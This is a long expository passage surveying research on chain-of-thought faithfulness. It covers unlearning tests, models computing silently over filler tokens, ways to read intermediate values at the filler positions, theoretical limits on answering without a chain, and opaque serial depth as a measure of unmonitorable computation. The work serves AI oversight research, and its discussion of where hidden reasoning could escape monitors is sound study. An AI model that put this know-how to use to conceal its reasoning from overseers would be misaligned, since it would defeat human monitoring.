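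One test briefly trains the model to make a single reasoning step less likely, targeting only content words such as nouns, verbs and numbers. The model then answers the original question again without a chain of thought. If the answer changes, the model was probably using that information even when it answered directly. The test restarts from the original model for each step.

The main risk is that altering the model damages it more generally. To check for this, Tutek and colleagues asked each altered model 20 other questions from the same set. On average, at least 94.8% of the answers stayed the same, and accuracy on general exam questions hardly changed.

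They compared unlearning with planting a mistake in the chain, using four models and four sets of multiple-choice questions. Unlearning changed a larger share of answers in 12 of the 16 combinations. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ARC Challenge, for example, it changed 40% of answers, while planted mistakes changed 16%. One exception was a small Microsoft model on questions needing several facts, where unlearning changed 22% of answers and planted mistakes changed 50%.

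Tutek and colleagues treat their result as a lower bound on faithfulness. An unchanged answer may mean that the chain was unfaithful, that the unlearning failed, or that the model had a second valid line of reasoning, which is a new form of the alternative-route problem. More thorough unlearning changed more answers but also did more damage to the model, so it does not fully solve the problem.

The method needs access to the model's parameters and a separate round of training for every sentence, so Tutek and colleagues used at most 250 questions from each set. They also expect facts to be easier to unlearn than arithmetic. The method requires the model to give the same answer with and without a chain, so it cannot test problems the model can't solve without one. Where it applies, it can show that the model uses the same facts to answer directly as it does in the written chain, but not whether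 it relied on the chain when it first answered.

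## Can a model compute over meaningless filler?

If an answer stays likely in a substantivity test, researchers usually conclude that the model was using the forward passes over its chain for reasoning it did not write down. This assumes that a model can do useful work while it reads text unrelated to the question. Several recent models can, although almost none in the 2023 experiments could, and how much they benefit depends heavily on the model, the task and the filler.

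### How a row of dots can do work

Suppose a question asks for the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon, and ten dots stand between the question and the answer. At each dot, the network can use attention to draw on its internal states at earlier tokens. The work could then go as follows:

1. At the first few dots, the network reads the question and retrieves tungsten's number, 74.
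2. At later dots, it retrieves carbon's number, 6.
3. Where the answer begins, it reads both numbers from the dots' internal states and adds them to get 80.

The text never changes, so a person reading it sees only ten dots and the answer.

The dots allow the network to do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. Only a written word can carry a late layer's result back to the first layer. In a network with 60 layers, any sequence of steps that depend on one another must therefore fit within those 60 layers, however many dots there are.

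### Small models trained to use dots

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a network can learn to compute over meaningless filler. They trained a small model, with four layers and 34 million parameters, on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model reads a list of multi-digit entries and decides whether any three of them add up to zero in every column, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three entries qualify because the columns add up to 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10.

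This puzzle splits into parts that different dots can handle. One dot can add 73 and 27 digit by digit, dropping carries, to get 90, while other dots add other pairs. In the next layer, each dot checks for an entry that would bring its sum to zero, as 10 does here. The answer position then only has to detect one dot that found such an entry.

On puzzles with 12 entries, the model scored 100% with dots and 66% without them. The second score was close to guessing, even though the model without dots trained for five times as long. With six entries, a model could learn the puzzle with or without dots. Pfau and colleagues also retrained only the last attention layer of the trained network to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 60% of them, which suggests that the dots held results needed for the answer.

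The models needed specific training examples to learn this method. Half of their examples had the sums of the pairs written out where the dots would be. When Pfau and colleagues trained models on dots alone, accuracy on 14-entry lists stayed at about 71%, no better than with no filler. When the written examples instead had later steps that depended on earlier ones, the model gained nothing from dots in eight of nine runs. Most reasoning in ordinary text has steps that depend on each other in this way, so the result may explain why the chatbots of 2023 could not use filler.

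### Large models with no special training

By December 2025 that explanation no longer applied to the leading models. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt gave models 907 fairly easy competition maths problems, mostly from American middle-school contests. The prompt included ten example problems with answers but no working. Each problem was followed by the numbers from 1 to 300, and the model then had to answer immediately. For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt prefilled the response with "Answer:" so that they could not start reasoning in words. This is the experiment in which Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45% to 51%.

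The prompt told the model that the filler would give it extra space to process the problem. A commenter wondered whether this sentence, rather than the filler, had made the model try harder. Greenblatt then varied the wording:

| What the prompt said about filler | Was there filler? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | 45.2% |
| It gives extra space to process the problem | yes | 51.1% |
| Nothing | yes | 50.4% |
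| It is a distraction | yes | 51.1% |
| It gives extra space to process the problem | no | 45.8% |

How the filler was described made almost no difference. Promising filler without supplying it had no effect, and filler helped even when described as a distraction in the prompt. The content of the filler also mattered little. Accuracy was 50% with repeated dots and 51% with the dummy Latin text "lorem ipsum". More filler did not always help, as accuracy was slightly lower with numbers up to 3,000 than with numbers up to 300.

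Repeating the problem five times also raised Claude Opus 4.5 to 51%, and for some weaker models it worked better than filler. Unlike filler, a repeat carries information about the question. The network processes text from left to right, so it processes the early words of the first copy without access to the rest of the problem. Every word in the second copy can draw on the whole problem.

Filler did not measurably help GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 46% to 53% on the competition problems, but on nested arithmetic it fell from 53% to 32% with filler and rose to 68% with repeats. Greenblatt could not prefill Gemini's answer, so trouble with the answer format may partly explain the fall.

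### Reading what happens at the dots

Higher accuracy does not show what a model does at the filler positions. To find out, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, whose internal states are accessible. Neither model had the reinforcement learning that developers use to make models write long chains. Filler raised accuracy on all four of their tasks:

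| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | the age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two facts | the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, added | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| A letter of a name | the last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | see below | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The systems of equations use nonsense names and include irrelevant variables. In one problem, bec is 50, cad is 2 × bec − 21, and the question asks for 2 × cad − 29. The model has to compute 100, 79, 158 and finally 129. Kimi K2 had a slightly easier version of this task.

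These gains depended on the task. DeepSeek V3's accuracy on equations nearly doubled, but Greenblatt had found no clear gain for the model on nested arithmetic (17% to 18%). Net gains can also understate how many answers filler changes. On the two-fact questions, filler turned about 9% of DeepSeek V3's answers from wrong to right and a smaller share from right to wrong.

Brauer and colleagues first measured attention in DeepSeek V3. Without filler, at most 16% of the answer position's attention went to the question. With filler, this share fell to 3–4% in the same layer, while 13–18% went to the filler. The filler positions in turn attended to the question. In both cases, most of the answer position's attention went to the instructions and solved examples.

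They then used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to an earlier layer's internal state, to see which words or numbers that state would produce. On the two-fact questions, the first number was easiest to read at the first few dots and the second number at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

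On the equations, the values appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers with filler as without it, but spread over more positions. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its working instead, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Filler therefore seems to give the model more positions for its ordinary single-pass computation, rather than a silent chain of thought. The comparison is visual and covers only one task.

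It also explains how filler can help with equations, even though they look like a sequence of dependent steps. Four short steps fit easily into about 60 layers. The difficulty was presumably doing them reliably in so few positions, with several decoy variables to keep apart.

### Swapping the dots between questions

Researchers may be able to read a number from a dot even if the model doesn't use it. To test whether the model does, Brauer and colleagues moved the contents of the dots from one question to another. In each of 500 pairs, the two questions added the same number to different facts. One question might ask for Mozart's age at death plus 93 (128), and the other for the atomic number of silicon plus 93 (107).

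For every token, the network stores values that later tokens can access through attention. The experimenters ran both questions with 100 dots, then copied only the values stored at the dots from the silicon run into the Mozart run. If the model uses those values to produce its answer, 107, the answer to the silicon question, should become more likely. The answer to the question that supplied the values typically rose from about 96th place among the candidates for the next token to 11th, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

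The same swap on 409 pairs of equation problems moved the other question's answer from about 236th place to 15th. It changed the model's answer in 35% of cases, usually to one that was wrong for both questions. The model gave the other question's answer in only 6% of cases, possibly because the original question was still in the text and the model could draw on it directly.

The location of the numbers also mattered. On two-fact questions with 50 dots, copying only the 12 filler positions where the first number was readable changed the rank 93% as much as copying all 53. Copying the other 41 had little effect. The numbers readable at particular dots therefore influence the answer.

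Overseers could use the same internal states for monitoring. Brauer and colleagues built an automatic procedure that collects the words and numbers most prominent at the filler positions and asks another language model to interpret them. With the better interpreter, it recovered the intermediate values in 82–94% of the problems that the original model had answered correctly. But the intermediate values in these tasks all fit in a word or number, and a plan to deceive someone might not show up so clearly. The procedure also requires access to the model's internal states.

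### When the kind of filler matters

Greenblatt's results with dots, numbers and Latin suggest that any filler works, which is true of Claude Opus 4.5 but not of models in general. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler, including digits of pi, animal names and the word "pause" repeated. On one multiplication task, nearly all of them helped Claude Opus 4.5 and none hurt its performance.

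The effect of filler on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B depended much more on the kind of filler and the prompt. Digits of pi and random numbers lowered its accuracy on four-digit multiplication when the prompt contained no solved examples, but raised it when the prompt contained ten examples with the same filler in them. The fillers that lowered accuracy most without examples tended to raise it most with ten. At one filler length, 13 of the 17 kinds lowered accuracy without examples, while all 17 raised it with ten. A researcher who tried only one filler in one prompt could therefore conclude either that the model can use filler or that it can't.

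The comparison across 13 models used only counting from 1 to 100 as filler, so the failures may be due more to that choice than to the models. Counting raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 72% to 82% on multiplication and from 46% to 57% on nested arithmetic. It raised DeepSeek V3.2 from 71% to 78% on multiplication but did not improve its arithmetic. Qwen3-235B gained nothing on either task, although other fillers had helped it with multiplication.

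The largest apparent gain, Claude Opus 4.6's rise from 62% to 92% on nested arithmetic, is misleading. The model's interface does not allow a prefill, and the model often reasoned in words despite the instruction not to. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those outputs, which made up about 90% of the total in one version of the test. The problems that remained were probably the easier ones. Their main result, gains of up to 13 points, excludes this case.

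Filler can also make a model's answers wrong without affecting what it can work out. Qwen3.5-397B, a newer model, got 91% of the multiplication problems right with ten examples and no filler. Filler made of animal or fruit names cut this to zero, while Fibonacci numbers raised it slightly. The animal names made the model abandon the short answer format and write at great length, even when they made up only a quarter of the filler. Using this filler in a substantivity test would produce a misleadingly high score.

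### Filler that cannot see the question

The mechanism that Brauer and colleagues describe works only if the filler positions can read the question. Baherwani and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-235B by blocking attention from the filler to everything before it, while the answer position could still read both the question and the filler. When the prompt had no solved examples, counting as filler raised accuracy on multiplication from 57.3% to 60.9%, and accuracy was still 60.7% with the block. A second run of the comparison gave 41.8% without filler, 47.2% with filler, and 48.8% with filler and the block.

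The gain in these cases cannot come from multiplying the two numbers at the filler positions, because the model had no access to the numbers there. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the extra tokens may change how the model spreads its attention, or that the answer's position in the text may matter.

A rise in the correct answer's log-probability after filler is weak evidence of hidden calculation. In the same experiment, filler raised that log-probability by 0.63, and by 0.64 when the filler had no access to the question. With ten examples, digits of pi raised it by 0.33 while accuracy fell from 70.3% to 69.8%.

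A simpler control is to put the filler before the question, so that computation over the filler cannot use the question. Repeating "pause" after the question raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on multiplication from 72% to 81%, whereas repeating it before the question gave 73%. On nested arithmetic, filler after the question raised accuracy from 46% to 53%, and filler before it gave 44%. Brauer and colleagues also found no benefit from filler before the question on their tasks. For these models, most of the gain seems to depend on the filler having access to the question. The control is imperfect because moving the filler also shortens the distance between the question and the answer.

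Qwen3-235B may use filler in more than one way. When it counted variables in code, animal names helped it more as filler than Fibonacci numbers did. A simple detector could recover the correct count from the model's internal states at the animal names 70% of the time, compared with 55% at the Fibonacci numbers and 20% by chance. The filler positions evidently held information about the question on that task.

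### Training on another problem's reasoning

In the experiments on large models, the experimenter imposed the filler. Another way to study irrelevant text is to train a model from the start to write it. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, 2026) trained small models with 124 million parameters on computer-generated word problems, such as how many organs a salt marsh contains, given its manatees and their organs. All the arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning only the remainder after division by 23 counts, so a model that always answers 0 is right about 15% of the time.

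Each model was trained on the same kind of problems, of up to 15 operations, but with a different kind of chain. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Chains in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 99% | 83% |
| Taken from a different problem | 82% | 20% | 17% |
| None | 88% | 25% | 18% |
| Correct, with the first 30% of sentences scrambled | 99% | 75% | 44% |

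A model that wrote about the wrong problem still got 82% of its answers right, but the model that wrote no chain did better. The irrelevant chains therefore gave no help, and the 82% is not clear evidence of internalised reasoning. Both models could answer short problems directly, and both were close to always answering 0 on long ones. Matching each irrelevant chain to the problem's number of operations made no difference.

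Comparing Liu and colleagues' internalised organism with a copy trained with no chain could also show whether the irrelevant chains helped the organism at all on Binary Alternation.

Scrambling had a very different effect. Puduppully and colleagues replaced the opening sentences with the same words, names and numbers in random order. The model learned to write a jumbled opening followed by normal sentences, and on 15-operation problems it was right three times as often as the model with no chain. Part of this benefit surely comes from the intact sentences at the end. Even so, text that looks like nonsense may carry information about the problem, so a scrambled chain is a poor filler.

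Attempts to train a large model to use filler have not worked well either. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B on filler-and-answer outputs from Claude Opus 4.5, and separately used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers after filler. Both kinds of training made the model better at the tasks, but adding filler did not improve its performance further. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 73.6% with random numbers as filler and 73.2% without filler, a difference too small to distinguish from chance even on 10,000 problems. It remains unclear how other large models learned to use filler without such training.

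### The same reasoning at different lengths

If extra forward passes help, a wordy chain should work better than a brief one that contains the same reasoning. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) compared the two in 25 models. Wang and Reid had each model answer the same maths questions many times, then selected pairs of that model's chains in which one was at least 1.5 times as long as the other. A judge model confirmed that both chains followed the same plan, after the numbers in them had been hidden.

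Pairing chains by plan matters because models tend to write more when they find a question hard, which makes long chains look harmful. Among chains with the same plan, length made almost no difference to accuracy for most reasoning models. Across 13 of them, the longer chains were 0.5 percentage points less accurate. One exception was a family of models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its R1 model. These models gained about two points from longer chains. Where length helped, the extra text tended to contain checks of the answer. Restating or elaborating on a step made no difference.

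In another experiment, Wang and Reid gave six models a solution to each GSM8K problem with the final step removed. A solution of about 19 words raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over answering directly. Padding it to about 119 words with fluent but irrelevant text changed accuracy by −2.5 to +4.9 points. A fuller version of the same reasoning, at about 139 words, beat the padded one by 2 to 25 points.

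These results do not contradict the gains from filler in other models. The six models had at most about 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek V3 or Kimi K2, and may have been unable to use filler. They also had most of the solution in their context already, so there was little left to compute in the extra passes. In the 25-model comparison, even the shorter chains gave the model plenty of forward passes. Filler seems to help most when a capable model has no chain and the problem is slightly too large to solve in a single forward pass.

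Wang and Reid also had a model rewrite chains in brief and wordy forms that kept the same facts and operations. The wordy form usually improved accuracy by one to four points, and the benefit depended on which model did the writing. An earlier version of *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* reports that, on quiz questions, naming a person or thing in the chain raised the log-probability of that name as an answer by 12 to 17 nats. A rise of 12 nats multiplies the probability by more than 100,000. Irrelevant text that happens to mention a possible answer could therefore change the result a great deal.

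### Reading a substantivity score

Filler has at least three effects that a neutral control should not have. It can give the model room to calculate, it can make an answer more likely without the model calculating anything about the question, and it can disrupt the format. The first two effects lower the substantivity score, and the third raises it.

A low score therefore has several possible explanations. It helps to distinguish them by also measuring the probability of the original answer under two other conditions, one with no chain and one with filler tokens that cannot attend to the question.

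| What the model is doing | No chain | Filler after the question | Filler that cannot see the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | high | high | high |
| Calculating over the filler | low | high | low |
| Benefiting from extra text in general | low | high | high |

Like a low necessity score, even the middle row shows only what the model can do, not what it did in its original run.

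The substantivity score can be high even when filler has a large effect. Suppose the probability of the right answer matches DeepSeek V3's accuracy on the equations, at 0.31 with no chain and 0.61 with filler, and suppose it would be 0.95 after a written chain. The necessity score is then 0.92 and the substantivity score 0.81, even though filler has nearly doubled the answer's probability. Because the formula compares filler with the near-certain answer after a written chain, the substantivity score would not fall to 0.5 until filler raised the probability to about 0.86. Comparing filler with the no-chain condition makes its effect much easier to see.

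The choice of filler needs the same care. A model that gains nothing from counting may gain from animal names, so a test with one filler can miss an ability the model has. Trying many fillers and reporting the best result can suggest an ability the model lacks, since one of 17 will often look helpful by luck. An experimenter can choose the filler on one set of questions and measure its effect on another, using the same solved examples in both. The experimenter can also have the model write a sample of answers after each filler to check for a broken format, which the score alone would not reveal.

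## On which tasks must a model rely on its reasoning?

A necessity test measures whether one model needed its chain of thought on one set of questions. For some tasks, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Ceiling of a Task* that no transformer, however it was trained, can exceed a fixed accuracy without the chain. On the hardest of these tasks, that limit is the accuracy of guessing.

The argument rests on the fixed depth of a forward pass. A longer question or a row of dots adds only parallel computation, while tokens that the model writes itself are the only ones that add sequential steps.

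### The ceiling of a task

Computer scientists study such limits with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, and its size is the number of gates. By He and colleagues' definition, a circuit is shallow if its depth stays fixed as the input grows and its size grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Its gates can compute AND, OR and NOT, or take a majority vote over any number of inputs, which allows the circuit to count. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that one forward pass of a transformer is a shallow circuit in this sense if the network stores its numbers with modest precision.

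The ceiling of a task is the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it:

ceiling = highest value, over all circuits of a given depth and size, of P(the circuit gives the right answer)

The probability is over questions drawn at random from the task. The definition fixes the circuit's depth and size first because, for questions of any one length, a large enough circuit could be a lookup table of answers.

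He and colleagues distinguish three degrees of seriality:

- **Inherently serial:** no shallow circuit is right on every question, though one may be right on nearly all of them.
- **Average-case serial:** the ceiling stays below 100% by a fixed margin as the questions get longer.
- **Maximally serial:** the ceiling falls to the accuracy of guessing.

### Combining rearrangements

The test case is a puzzle about combining moves. Suppose the letters ABCDE are in a row. Move P takes the first letter and puts it third, and move Q takes the third letter and puts it last. The sequence P, Q, P then gives:

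ABCDE → BCADE → BCDEA → CDBEA

The sequence P, P, Q gives CADEB instead, so it isn't enough to count how often each move occurs.

In the full task, each move is one of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, a set called A5. The model reads a random sequence of moves and names the single rearrangement with the same overall effect. The task is easy if the chain gives the running result after every move, because each step only combines the last result with the next move.

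He and colleagues compare A5 with three other sets of elements:

| What the model combines | Chance of guessing right | Ceiling for long sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, added modulo 60 | 1/60 | 1 |
| A4 × Z5, another group of 60 elements | 1/60 | 1 |
| All 120 rearrangements of five objects (S5) | 1/120 | 1/60 |
| The 60 even rearrangements (A5) | 1/60 | 1/60 |

Addition has a ceiling of 1 because the order of the numbers doesn't matter, so a shallow circuit can add them all at once. In S5, a circuit can count the odd permutations to tell whether the result is odd or even, which rules out half of the 120 candidates and doubles the chance of a correct guess. A5 has no such shortcut, so it is maximally serial.

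How much a model must rely on its reasoning also depends on which questions it is given. If nearly all A5 sequences contained at most three moves that change anything, a shallow circuit could pick those out and combine them. The task would still be inherently serial, but a necessity test on typical questions might show no drop in accuracy.

The ceilings for A5 and S5 depend on a standard conjecture that no shallow circuit can solve every A5 problem. Nobody had proved this conjecture when He and colleagues published their work in September 2026.

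### Why removing the chain must hurt

The necessity theorem covers any replacement that ignores what the chain contained, such as dots, random tokens or a second copy of the question:

accuracy after the replacement ≤ ceiling of the task

The proof follows the steps of the test itself:

1. The model writes its chain over many forward passes, but the experimenter throws the chain away, so none of that work reaches the answer.
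2. A shallow circuit can produce the replacement text from the question alone.
3. The model reads the question and the replacement, then answers in one more forward pass, which is also a shallow circuit.
4. One shallow circuit feeding into another still has a fixed depth, so the two together are a shallow circuit and cannot beat the ceiling.

An answer of several tokens adds a few passes, but the proof still holds as long as their number stays fixed. It also holds however the model was trained.

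A model that reliably solves long A5 problems therefore cannot be reasoning post hoc, because it could not have computed the answers before writing anything. The theorem also has a consequence for log-probabilities: if accuracy without the chain is 1/60, the right answer's average surprisal without it is at least ln 60, or about 4.09 nats. The chain need not be readable, since the theorem applies equally to a chain written in a private code.

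The sequence of moves may have to be very long before a model needs its chain, though, because a network could combine the moves in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A million moves would take only 20 rounds, which would fit in a network with 60 layers even if each round took three layers. The theorem doesn't give the length at which a particular model starts to need its chain.

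He and colleagues prove two more theorems, about the chain itself. According to the depth theorem, no shallow circuit can write chains much like those of a successful model. Let η be the distance between the imitated chains and the model's own, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. Then:

η ≥ accuracy with the model's own chain − ceiling

For a model that always solves long A5 problems, η is at least 59/60. The proof reuses the necessity theorem, because an imitation written from the question alone also replaces the chain without using it. No training method can therefore compress the reasoning for such a task into a fixed number of tokens that works at every problem length.

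According to the locality theorem, once the chain ends, the model needs only one forward pass to answer, so a shallow circuit must be able to get the answer from the question and the finished chain. The model has already done all the work that must happen step by step in the chain.

### Small transformers trained on the puzzle

He and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on sequences of up to 128 elements. Models that learned to write the running result reached 100% accuracy on A5 at every length. Replacing the chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template reduced accuracy to 1.5–1.9%, close to the ceiling of 1.7%. Models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer still needed the chain, scoring 71–80% with it and 1.4–1.9% without it on sequences of 32 moves.

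Other models learned to answer A5 problems without a chain. During training, they received the correct running result at every position as a target. The number of moves they could follow depended on their layers:

| Layers | Moves followed correctly |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 |
| 4 | about 30 |
| 8 | about 110 |

In another experiment, four-layer models wrote the running result only after every second move, or less often. None did better than guessing. He and colleagues present this as evidence that a chain must grow with the input. But four layers were enough to follow 30 moves with no chain, so they must also be enough to combine two moves per step. The models probably failed because training didn't find a way to do this.

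On addition modulo 60, models trained to use a chain also did no better than guessing without it, although models trained without one could add 128 numbers. The theorem sets an upper limit on accuracy without the chain but no lower limit. A model that has always used its chain may never have learned a shortcut that exists, so its failure without the chain does not show that the task requires one.

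### Open models fall even where they need not

He and colleagues also put the puzzles into words for four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. An object starts in one of 60 named orientations, such as "Upright-North", and the prompt lists a series of rotations and what each one does. The chains could be up to 2,048 tokens long. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model with its chain and with filler of the same length.

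| Task | Length 4 | Length 8 | Length 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | 62% → 1% | 29% → 1% | 4% → 2% |
| Addition modulo 60 | 60% → 1% | 14% → 1% | 1% → 1% |
| Counting marked items | 99% → 97% | 97% → 38% | 97% → 17% |

He and colleagues had expected filler to do almost no harm on addition and counting, since both have a ceiling of 1. Instead, it hurt performance on addition about as much as on A5. The models seem to work through every version step by step rather than use the shortcut that addition allows. The theorem doesn't explain the A5 result at length 4 either, because combining four rotations takes only two rounds of pairing. These models depended on their chains even though the tasks did not require it.

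*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that written reasoning improved results only on inherently sequential benchmarks. The addition results show that this is not a general rule. A shallow circuit can do the sums, so they are not inherently sequential, but the largest Qwen3 model still went from 1% with filler to 60% with a chain of thought.

### Competition maths

Nobody knows the ceilings of ordinary benchmarks. He et al. used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the 2024 and 2025 exams from AIME, a harder American contest. They tested Qwen3-32B on all three sets, and three smaller DeepSeek-R1 models on MATH-500 only. After changing the chain of thought, they prefilled the start of the final answer and prevented the model from reasoning further.

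Replacing the chain with filler lowered the four models' accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points. It lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 82 points on AIME 2024 and 69 on AIME 2025. The models still solved 13% to 33% of MATH-500 problems without their chains, and the largest model solved the most.

The accuracy that remains without a chain shows what these models can do in one pass, but a better-trained model might do more. The theorems can't determine which MATH-500 problems need a chain either, because they concern inputs of growing length, and MATH-500 is a fixed set of 500 problems that a large enough lookup table could answer.

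A model trained to answer directly may still need a chain of thought. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to answer GSM8K problems without intermediate steps. Its accuracy was 5.2%, compared with 20.6% with the steps.

### Why a shuffled chain can still work

Shuffling the chain's sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points for any model and benchmark. Shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy as much as removing the chain. With shuffled tokens, Qwen3-32B scored 0% on AIME and 33% on MATH-500.

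The chain for 264 + 964 shows why the two results differ. With its sentences shuffled, it might read: "So the answer is 1228. Add 900 to 264 to get 1164. Split 964 into 900 and 64." The model only has to find the sentence that states the answer, which it can do in one pass. The order of the steps may have been essential when the model wrote them, but the experimenter shuffles the sentences after the chain already contains the answer.

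Shuffling the tokens scatters "12", "28", "11" and "64" among the words, making it hard to tell which belong together. The right answer still appeared intact in 33% to 45% of the token-shuffled chains. He et al. argue that recovering the answer requires putting the tokens back in order, which takes more sequential steps than one forward pass allows.

Their own work suggests another explanation for a drop in accuracy after shuffling. They built two artificial models that write identical chains of running results followed by many copies of the answer. One model answers with the most common token in the chain, so shuffling has no effect on it. The other first checks that the chain is in order and gives a fixed answer if it isn't, so shuffling reduces its accuracy to chance. The drop can therefore come from how a model reads its chain, including simple unfamiliarity with scrambled text.

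He and colleagues apply the same reasoning to other changes:

| Change | If accuracy stays high | If accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the chain | The model can answer without it | The model needed its content |
| Keep only the beginning | The answer was already settled by then | The model could not finish in one pass |
| Shuffle the chain | The answer is readable in any order | No conclusion about the chain |
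| Reword or relabel the chain | The model uses features that survive the change | No conclusion about the chain |

The last entry is right for relabelling, which swaps one set of symbols for another without losing information, but too strong for rewording, which can destroy a hidden code. Liu and colleagues' paraphrasability test relies on this effect of rewording.

The results for erasing and shuffling were broadly similar in 19 versions of Qwen3 after further reinforcement learning, including some trained with random rewards. Three more versions had the same accuracy whatever happened to the chain. Their final answers did not depend on it, so He and colleagues left them out of the comparison.

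### Opaque serial depth

The ceiling is a property of a task. A related measure, opaque serial depth, describes how much sequential computation a model could do between one readable piece of text and the next. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) treats the model's whole run as one circuit and marks the points that a person can interpret, such as the tokens of the chain. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between such points in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same thing.

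Adding or multiplying two numbers counts as one step, and so does applying a simple function to one number. Adding many numbers takes a tree of additions, so a sum of four numbers needs two steps and a sum of 1,024 needs ten. For a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units and one output, the count is:

- **First layer:** one multiplication and one simple function, for 2 steps.
- **Second layer:** one multiplication, a sum of four numbers and one simple function, for 4 steps.
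- **Output:** one multiplication and a sum of four numbers, for 3 steps.

The total is 9. Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length:

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

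Their automatic calculator gives bounds about 28% higher than the hand calculation but takes seconds instead of hours. It gave a bound of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses about as many parameters per token. The 4,096 bound is for texts of only 512 tokens, but that explains little of the gap. In the hand calculation, shortening the texts to 512 tokens would lower the Gemma model's bound only from 8,754 to 8,626.

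### What counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which points count as interpretable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a stricter rule. Working mainly at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, they count a point as readable only if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code.
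- Its outputs there are still limited to tokens that got their meaning from that training.
- Developers have not changed the model to treat those tokens as some other kind of data.

A developer can check these conditions before training begins. But as a result, a chain still counts as readable even if later training turns it into gibberish, so a low depth does not guarantee a legible chain.

Sheffield and colleagues also allow a single step to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, which makes it possible to merge operations. Their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half the earlier figure for the same model. Comparisons between models therefore make sense only within one method. For a standard transformer, their measure is roughly:

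depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the width of the network, S is the length of the text in tokens, and each logarithm is rounded up. A model with 60 layers and a width of 4,096, processing a text of about a million tokens, would have a depth of 5,100. Doubling the length of the text would add only 60 to the depth, while doubling the number of layers would double it.

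### How the design of a model changes its depth

Models that reason in text return to a readable point at every token, so a longer chain hardly increases their opaque depth. Other designs can increase it enormously:

| Design | Effect on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer with a written chain | One forward pass |
| Mamba or DeltaNet, which carry a running internal state | Moderately higher |
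| Looped transformer, which repeats its layers before each token | Multiplied by the number of loops |
| Latent reasoning, as in Coconut | Multiplied by the number of unwritten steps |
| Lasting memory of internal states | No fixed limit |

Small details of how a model stores results can affect its opaque depth. In the LessWrong post *recurrent kv cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (2026), MBaert describes a looped model that makes at most ten passes per token but has only five slots for storing results. The sixth pass overwrites the first slot, so the first pass on the next token can read the result of a later pass on the previous one. Opaque depth can then grow with the length of the text, despite the ten-pass limit on each token.

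Sheffield and colleagues found no depth above 17,000 among open models that reason in text. They estimate that continuing to scale ordinary transformers would raise depth by about 22% a year, while switching to latent reasoning could raise it far more.

These figures are the most steps a design permits, and a model may use far fewer. Most of the 1,954 steps in Gemma 3 1B are levels of addition inside large sums, which do not resemble separate steps of an argument. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an extreme case, a minor operation that repeatedly rescales 16 numbers contributes about 12,200 steps. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their measure because the operation could not support dangerous reasoning.

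A model with high depth can still be largely transparent in practice. DiffusionGemma, a Google model that refines its text over several rounds, has a high depth under Redwood's rules because it passes internal states from one round to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) concludes that the model keeps most of the transparency of an ordinary written chain of thought, but warns that future models of this kind may not.

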